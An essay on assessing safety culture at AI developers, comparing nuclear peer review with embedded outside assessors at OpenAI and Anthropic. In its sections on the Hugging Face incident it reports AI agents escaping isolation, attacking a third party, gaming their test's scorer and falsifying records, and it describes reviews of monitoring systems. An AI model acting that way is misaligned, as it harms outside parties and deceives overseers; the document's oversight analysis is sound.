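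Without the interviews, DNV might have taken the low response in Country 2 for indifference and sent more reminders with suspicious-looking links. The high score for incident reporting should worry other companies most, because staff were sincerely willing to report incidents but many didn't know what counted as one.

The survey also failed to reflect a difference that DNV already knew about. DNV had chosen the two countries because staff in Country 1 generally did better than staff in Country 2 in tests with fake phishing emails. Only one of the survey's nine topics showed a significant difference, and it favoured Country 2. With 34 answers from that country, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. The interviews did not explain the mismatch. Bach and colleagues suggest that the policy on links may have made staff in Country 2 better at spotting phishing, but this is hard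 to reconcile with their worse test results.

External staff made up 56% of the survey's respondents in Country 1, but none of them agreed to be interviewed. The researchers learned about these workers' computers and training only from their permanent colleagues.

### Cost, secrecy and rehearsed answers

A two-week visit by 20 people takes 40 person-weeks of skilled work, excluding preparation and report writing. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, or $5 million per member, though this also pays for training and other services. Its members were due to lend it an estimated 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A leading AI developer could afford such sums, but it would find it harder to get 20 outsiders who understand its work and are not employed by a competitor.

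Confidentiality is harder to solve with money. INPO considers it essential, because staff speak frankly only if they trust that what they say will stay private. But investors, journalists and the public then learn nothing about a particular plant. If an AI developer announced that it had passed a peer review, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had praised it or urged it to stop. One compromise would be to publish the scope of the review, the number of serious findings and how many are still open after a year, while keeping interviews and technical details private.

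Peers may also be lenient. INPO gets most of its money from members' dues, and apart from its own chief executive, its board consists of chief executives from the companies it reviews. Polich thought the evaluators were very good at collecting facts, but noticed that their notes did not always show how serious those facts were. By 2007, INPO had not given any plant a 5 for more than a decade, and Bradshaw even told union members that the scale ran from 1 to 4. Perhaps no plant deserved a 5, but a grade that reviewers never give doesn't warn anyone. But a reviewer from another plant also has a reason to be strict, since an accident anywhere could hurt the whole industry.

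DNV's interviewers had backgrounds in psychology and human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment and procedures), and they rehearsed with two mock interviews. A team needs people with this training as well as engineers, because engineers who review another company's tests may know exactly which technical question to ask but not notice when someone hesitates before answering.

Staff can also rehearse. They know roughly when the reviewers are coming, and WANO's *Performance Objectives* (2024) encourages members to use the objectives regularly. Regular use improves safety if it changes how people work, but staff who only learn the right phrases can mislead reviewers. INPO had a partial remedy in 1990, when it did not let plants see its evaluators' detailed instructions on what to look for. Reviewers can also choose interviewees themselves, ask for recent examples and check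 these against records. Coaching staff to say they would stop an unsafe job is much easier than inventing a job that someone stopped last month and faking the records.

Polich was also concerned that nothing ensured a team checked every objective. Evaluators followed the problems they came across, while NRC maintenance inspectors had to cover every item on a fixed list or decide what to do about any gap. Following problems is a good way to understand them, but a team could overlook a danger that nobody mentioned.

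### What reviewers missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the hot, pressurised water. The leak had left signs for years, including rust that clogged air filters and boric acid that coated the cooling equipment.

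INPO and the NRC had both been reviewing the plant. An NRC task force later concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on experience with similar leaks. It also found that the NRC had not put together the information it already had.

INPO's earlier reports on Davis-Besse are confidential, so outsiders can't check what its teams saw. But INPO did not give the plant a 5, its rating for plants with a substantially reduced safety margin, in the years when acid was eating through the lid. INPO said that no plant had received a 5 for over a decade, a period that includes those years.

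There are several likely reasons. The lid is inside the reactor's containment building, and people can inspect it closely only when the reactor is shut down. Polich describes a thorough walk through the accessible parts of a plant but only a quick look at high-radiation areas. The review teams may also have lacked the right specialists. In 2003 INPO started separate visits to look for this kind of corrosion, and it explained in its 2007 report that such visits use expertise that ordinary review teams typically don't have.

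INPO also changed its written standards, publishing principles for safety culture in November 2004 and adding them to its performance objectives the following year. It maintains that culture had been part of everything it did since 1979, but before 2005 the objectives its teams used included no such principles. INPO told every US plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own respect for safety periodically, and resolve any abnormal condition that nobody could readily explain.

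That last instruction is probably the most useful for reviewers. A clogged filter is a minor maintenance problem, and a team could accurately record that staff replaced it each time, but the danger was in the cause of the repeated clogging. At an AI developer, a safety test might keep failing for no clear reason, and engineers might rerun it until it passes. Reviewers could ask for a list of such oddities and find out who has to explain them.

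Interviews might have helped at Davis-Besse, but evidence gathered afterwards can't show whether they would have. *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*, a page by Aubrey Daniels, a consultancy that works in this field, reports that an independent evaluation in 2003 found "very top-down" decisions and mixed messages about safety and production. By then the hole in the reactor head was widely known, and the assessors knew what to ask.

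### Which conditions AI developers have

INPO credits its success to the involvement of chief executives, a constant focus on nuclear safety, broad industry support, accountability, independence and confidentiality. An AI industry body could easily write all of these into its founding documents. But the pressures of a shared reputation, insurance and a regulator better explain why nuclear companies put up with intrusive reviews.

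Nuclear companies support INPO because what happens at one of them affects them all. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring strict rules for everyone. A smaller failure, however, may just send customers to a competitor. US electricity companies mostly served separate areas when they founded INPO, so a visiting engineer would learn little that could be used to compete with the host. AI developers compete directly, and a good reviewer would see some of their most valuable secrets.

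Developers would also struggle to write an AI equivalent of INPO's objectives because, as Manheim noted, the field does not agree on its risks. Keeping the objectives up to date would be hard too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes that critics of the comparison point to AI's fast, uncertain development. Hatz defends such comparisons partly because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. Here the difficulty seems manageable, because developers could start with matters they already agree on, such as keeping accurate test records and protecting people who report problems.

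Insurance is the condition AI developers most clearly lack. A nuclear company with a bad review can expect to pay more for insurance, and one that leaves INPO may struggle to get insured. AI developers don't seem to have a collective insurer that uses confidential safety reviews to set premiums. Without one, a developer that dislikes its review can leave with few consequences.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can stop a plant from operating, which gives companies a strong reason to fix problems before its inspectors find them. AI developers face weaker regulation. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it does not license developers or keep inspectors on their premises.

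The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may soon reduce its oversight of the nuclear industry. At a March 2026 session recorded in the NRC's *Special Plenary* (2026), a senior official said the agency was considering "pretty ambitious updates" to its oversight because the industry had performed so well for so long. If the plants perform well partly because the NRC is watching, their performance could decline, but the change may also show how much peer review can do with less regulation behind it.

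INPO has only 22 members, so the small number of AI developers is less of an obstacle to peer review than it seems. Developers can also bring in outside reviewers before an industry body exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside reviewers access to internal material. Reviewers who don't work for a competitor avoid the problem of trade secrets, but they lack a peer's experience of running the same kind of company.

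## Outside reviewers working inside AI companies

An *embedded assessor* is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. The assessor could do much of what a nuclear peer reviewer does, such as sit in on a release meeting or ask an engineer why a team skipped a test. By early December 2026, outside reviewers working inside OpenAI and Anthropic had studied AI models, their safeguards and the pace of research, but none of their announced assignments was to assess safety culture.

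### Four levels of assurance

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can give. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, and all three organisations later became assessors at OpenAI. These contributors know auditing first-hand and would also benefit if companies bought more of it.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

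| Level | Length | Access to staff | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Key staff, on governance and reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everyone relevant, plus internal messages about safety and security | Extremely sophisticated deception |
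| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with interviews at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Very roughly, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

By the paper's account, the recommended minimum, AAL-1, can't reveal a gap between policy and practice because auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they also read release checklists, decision records and escalation logs, which show when staff took a concern to someone more senior. They then ask people in several departments how the company makes decisions in practice.

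The paper includes an assessment of safety culture itself only at AAL-3. This seems too late, because AAL-3 also depends on technology for tracking a company's computing and training runs, and the paper says AAL-3 is possible in early 2027 at the earliest. A culture assessment needs time with staff far more than it needs tamper-proof records. DNV learned a lot about its own culture from 30 interviews. The paper also argues that knowing how a company works, including who writes its documents and under what incentives, helps auditors decide how far to trust everything else they see, which is a reason to start early. It suggests deep assessments of slow-changing matters such as culture once or twice a year.

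The paper also proposes that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would help at any level, because otherwise a company can improve its results by withholding its worst records.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and are unusually frank about the limits of their work.

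The outside review team was originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data, and they could not run the main model involved.

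The team found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for ways to fool their test's automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, although every case the team found was a small experiment.

The team's check on its own data is worth copying. OpenAI had assembled the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed relevant agents. It later supplied a much larger set. The team picked 100 agent messages at random, looked for the transcript each came from, and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Someone assessing safety culture could check whether incident reports are complete in the same way. If a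 company hands over 20 reports, the assessor can pick ten emergency software changes from the engineering records and count how many have a matching report.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which made bad behaviour look more innocent. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no case of lying. They think they could not have done the job in the time without AI. An assessor who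 has AI summarise thousands of staff messages will face similar problems, and should read a random sample of the originals.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. The team said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, about the estimated cost of a whole AAL-1 audit.

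The METR team also disclosed that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. Few reviewers admit to this pressure, though almost any who need an invitation will feel it.

### What the investigation left out

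The team and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, six about the models and their behavior and one about whether the test's design had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company investigated the incident and what it planned to fix.

Several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, about two months before the attack. A culture assessment could have examined when staff first noticed this, whom they told and whether anyone had the authority to stop the tests. The answers might have been reassuring, because staff may have recognised the pattern only afterwards.

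OpenAI's own 37-page report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, has a wider scope. It covers events from before the attack to the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the report, OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped it identify changes to its policies and procedures. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

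A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash. The comparison is especially apt for culture, because the NTSB was free to ask about supervisors and could therefore report that they rarely watched the videos of their drivers.

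### Who approves the text

Outside reviewers already had access to AI companies before the incident, with tighter limits on what they could disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. The exercise covered whole companies, which is a step towards what a culture assessment needs.

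METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026, partly using the company's updated answers to a METR questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. Even reviewers with privileged access may therefore rely partly on a company's questionnaire answers, and the company may have a say in the published wording.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another exercise, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices had to stay in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, which did not show where OpenAI had made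 redactions.

### The November programme

El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed permanent access for independent outside auditors. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. That month OpenAI also agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to independent assessments of its "safety controls", the company's words as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could satisfy that wording without letting anyone examine its culture.

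On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Staff and internal messages | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Four months | Pre-approved staff; no Slack | Two reports, after redaction; limits on using what staff say |
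| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Researchers who can give context; no Slack | Own report, after redaction; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | No staff access listed; no Slack | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Not stated | No staff access listed; no Slack | Findings as the work progresses |

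Slack is the messaging tool that OpenAI's staff use at work. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look at training, testing and the internal use of models at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

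This rule works fairly well for facts about models. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. But if three engineers say they have stopped raising concerns because their manager gets angry, Apollo can't check this in the logs and could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed that its staff were afraid. Asking for that confirmation might also reveal who had talked.

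The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted findings. The list of refused requests may be useful evidence about safety culture, because it will show how OpenAI behaved when openness was inconvenient.

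METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it is examining. OpenAI also provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but it and METR had not settled the scope. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. That may make it useful to OpenAI, but the public should not count it as independent oversight.

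### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics soon pointed out that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This requirement will probably make employees hesitate to report serious problems.

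OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three described the new terms as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Staff who meet the new assessors will know about the firings, whether or not they were justified.

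Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, says that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. CNA reports that companies also fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

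The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but how much this matters depends on what an assessor is trying to judge. An assessor checking whether a test catches deceptive models needs the test, the models and the results, and probably doesn't need Slack messages. But those messages may be the best evidence of whether staff can delay a release. For example, an official record might read "Team agreed to proceed", while the messages from that afternoon show two people asking for another week and a manager telling them to drop it.

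If staff know that outsiders read their Slack messages, some will move to private chats, and Slack will become a less reliable record. An assessor could reduce this problem by asking for messages that were sent about a few past decisions before anyone knew a review was coming.

### Anthropic's programme and METR's proposal

Anthropic's programme gives assessors broader access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects security specialists' reactions to the announcement that six METR researchers would get this access. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison was unfavourable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expected six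 people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. METR has investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

In October 2026, METR proposed *alignment assessments*, which would examine whether a developer's AI agents act as intended and how bad the plausible failures are. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. It also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's November assignment was narrower than the proposal.

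There is also a shortage of people to do this work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having plenty of money. El Destape puts METR's fundraising at $71 million in six months. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, but it accepts free use of their models. Several of its staff used to work for these companies, so they know where to look but may share assumptions with them that an outsider would question.

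### Reviews of models, not of culture

OpenAI's November assignments and the summer reviews all concern models, safeguards or both. METR's alignment proposal is broader but still concerns what AI agents do, and METR's study at Anthropic was about the pace of research. None of them assesses safety culture, and thezvi observes that none of the four assignments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

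This is partly because of how the field defines its work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that test claims about their capabilities and safeguards. Most people who do this work are AI researchers, and few have the training in interviewing that DNV's team had.

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the company had an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development before safety and accountability. Whatever the embedded assessors find about safeguards, their assignments won't settle whether this allegation is true.

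The closest thing to an exception is a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin in early 2027. It should last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce can compare a few worrying results with what happened next, it will have evidence of whether safety findings change what OpenAI does.

### How this compares with a nuclear peer review

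Time isn't the main difference. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, more than twice what a typical nuclear team puts in during a two-week visit. The Hugging Face investigators had less than four person-weeks.

Nuclear reviewers move around the plant, so managers can't easily limit them to a few well-prepared interviewees. OpenAI, by contrast, approves which staff Apollo can talk to. Assessors can ask to talk to others and should record how often the company agrees.

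The AI reviews are weakest at observation. AI assessors can study models' work in great detail, but unlike nuclear reviewers, they have no announced assignment that includes watching people work. A developer could let them attend a release meeting. It could also run a drill in which a monitor flags a dangerous action at six on a Friday evening, to see who responds and whether they dare to stop an expensive training run.

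The public will see more of the AI reviews than of INPO's, which INPO keeps from the public. Transluce has editorial control and will publish its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and a ban on results from internal-only models. But an insurer with money at stake reads every INPO report in full, while only a committee on OpenAI's side receives Transluce's unredacted findings.

After a bad review of a nuclear plant, the company must respond to each finding, INPO follows up, and insurance may cost more. The terms that Transluce lists don't require OpenAI to respond to findings or fix anything. After the summer review of its monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Paying the same two researchers to return for a few days and retry the old exploits would cost little compared with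 the original review.

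## Checking whether an answer describes practice

Answers about safety culture are harder to test than a company's claim to have fixed a security hole, which someone can check by trying the same attack again. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sent nine AI companies a questionnaire with 35 questions, and five replied. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In a few cases, outsiders have later been able to compare what a developer wrote with what it did.

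### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which were lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their equity, which was often most of their total pay. The practice became public in May 2024 because a former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told a journalist.

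That July, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders raised the related problem that OpenAI's agreements were so restrictive that they seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent staff from doing so, and published its whistleblowing policy in October.

A document checklist could not have revealed the exit agreements, because OpenAI had not published them. A staff survey could easily have missed them too, since many people probably first read such paperwork when they leave. An engineer with four years at the company could have truthfully said that they knew of no limits on speaking up.

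The case shows that a practice that discourages criticism can stay hidden for about five years, even at a company where many people care about safety. It doesn't show how many safety concerns people kept to themselves because of it, or what OpenAI's contracts contain today. In its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it no longer has non-disparagement clauses in such agreements, except where the company and the employee both promise not to disparage each other. It also said its confidentiality clauses allow people to go to regulators. An assessor could check both statements by reading a few signed agreements.

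### Meta's policy and a former director's memoir

The institute also rated the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items. Meta averaged 4.7 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 1.0 for xAI. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids.

Meanwhile, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, had signed when she left. She had written a memoir about the company, and at Meta's request an arbitrator barred her from promoting it or disparaging Meta. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Transformer reports that at an event in London, she sealed her lips and gestured to the other speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

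The institute's list did include the relevant item, on whether a policy explicitly prevents non-disparagement agreements from blocking safety-related whistleblowing. Meta scored 0 on it, but a score of 10 would have raised its overall average only from 4.7 to 5.0. Anyone using such a list should check for zeros before looking at the total.

Meta also got 10 out of 10 for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework. But in its answers to the questionnaire, Meta said a protocol for such reports was still under development. Its general policy may already protect these people, but an assessor would want to know which rule applied when someone made a particular report.

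The Wynn-Williams case shows that Meta is willing to enforce such an agreement against a former director, and current staff have surely noticed. But writing a memoir is very different from reporting a dangerous test result internally, so the case can't show what happens to an engineer who does that.

### Promises to pause

According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

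This differs from a policy-practice gap because the companies changed the promise instead of breaking it, but the result is much the same for someone who had relied on it. A scorer who gave credit for the promise in 2025 was in effect predicting how the company would behave under pressure, and the promise was gone before anyone could test that prediction. Assessors should keep old versions of each framework and note what the company changed, when, and the reason it gave.

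A company with a weaker promise may still behave well. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The company's head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and had shown more deception. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training around this time.

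Giving up a release is stronger evidence of practice than a sentence in a framework, but this was one decision, and OpenAI made it while under heavy scrutiny for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. An assessor would want to know how often test results had delayed a release when OpenAI was under less scrutiny.

### A promise that Anthropic kept

A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before a user types anything. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted 25 updates across 13 models.

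The programmer Simon Willison found that the prompts Anthropic publishes leave out the descriptions of tools the model can use. Anthropic's promise to publish prompts also doesn't cover the service that other companies use to build Claude into their products. Within those limits, Anthropic has kept the promise, and anyone can look at the log.

xAI made a similar promise in 2025, after two unauthorised changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. When the institute collected its evidence in mid-2026, xAI had last updated its public collection of prompts in December 2025. The prompts may not have changed since then, or xAI may have stopped publishing them, and a reader can't tell which.

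Publishing a prompt is cheap, however, and Anthropic's good record here is only weak evidence about its more expensive promises.

### The author of OpenAI's safety reports resigns

David Robinson wrote or oversaw many of the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI. He led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to extracts from his resignation essay quoted by thezvi. The Atlantic published the essay on 3 October 2026 under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

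Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds problems and then strengthens the safeguards. He thinks this makes regular failures inevitable, and that they get worse as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met in three and a half years had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

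In a passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he calls his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". If he is right, a company with a broken safety culture could score very well on a survey that asks staff whether their colleagues care about safety.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The cancelled release is an example of this with a specific date. OpenAI also said it was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators.

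Staff at OpenAI disagreed about the essay. Joshua Achiam said the core of Robinson's criticism was correct and that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Another employee called iterative deployment a massive success and argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment.

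Robinson is a valuable witness because he knew the documents and saw how people worked. But people who leave in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay, and we can't tell from one resignation how many colleagues agree with him or whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. Robinson himself called incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face "typical of the industry", as Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports. He had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone.

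An assessor can check some of what he says. For example, OpenAI could count the people in its safety teams who have worked in aviation, nuclear power or a similar field, and explain which decisions those people can stop.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in effect alleged a policy-practice gap when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The office counts at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

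OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's culture, but his legal claims are that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's law on unfair competition. He could probably win on both without proving anything about culture, and a settlement might not settle whether the culture was to blame.

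The lawsuit could still help assessors if it brings out internal documents and sworn testimony. According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

### Why documents and practice drift apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations set up departments, policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. When they get in the way, people keep them on paper and carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Managers then avoid looking too closely, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. A school, for example, may check its teachers' certificates carefully but rarely look at what happens in their lessons.

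An AI developer's safety documents also have many outside readers, including regulators, customers and people who compile scorecards. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy a few months after the controversy over its exit agreements, and Transformer questions how much of this was public relations.

Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts some decoupling of policy from practice almost everywhere, so assessors can't use it to identify which developer has a dangerous amount. Companies also sometimes start to follow a policy they adopted for show, especially once staff begin to quote it.

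Checklists encourage decoupling when a company can satisfy an item cheaply. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all got 10 out of 10 for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation, which takes a sentence or two. All nine companies got 0 for each of these:

- watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation
- measuring whether the reporting system works
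- having an outside body certify it

The institute gives 0 when it finds no information, so some companies that scored 0 may do these things privately. Still, all three take continuing work, as does keeping a promise of resources. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI systems, but the team reportedly never got it.

Many wrong answers are honest. A company's policy or legal staff may know every rule without knowing that a manager in another department discourages people from using them. Staff see only part of the company, so questioning more people helps only if the assessor reaches those who have seen the rule in use.

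### Four things to ask for

For each item on a questionnaire, an assessor can ask for:

- the rule, and the date it took effect
- a dated record of its use
- the view of the staff it covers
- an instance that the assessor has observed or picked at random

The table applies this to three items from the institute's 2026 questionnaire, slightly shortened.

| Item | Rule | Dated record | Staff view | Observed or sampled instance |
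|---|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly must the company respond to a whistleblower? | Deadlines in the policy | Log of when each report arrived and when the company acknowledged, updated and closed it | People who made reports tell an outside analyst whether they heard back | Assessor sends a test report through the anonymous channel and times the reply |
| Do any employment or exit agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns? | Every template in use | List of enforcement letters, threats and waivers from the past two years | Former staff explain what they think they are allowed to say | Assessor picks 15 leavers from the payroll and reads what they signed |
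| Did the company release the same version of the model that went through the final safety tests? | Policy on which changes require new tests | Version numbers and dates in test reports and release logs | Testers say whether they knew about late changes | Assessor picks one release and compares the tested and released files |

Large developers in California should already have the log for the first item, because state law requires them to send monthly updates to covered staff who report a concern. A senior manager has to approve the test report in advance, without telling the people who handle reports.

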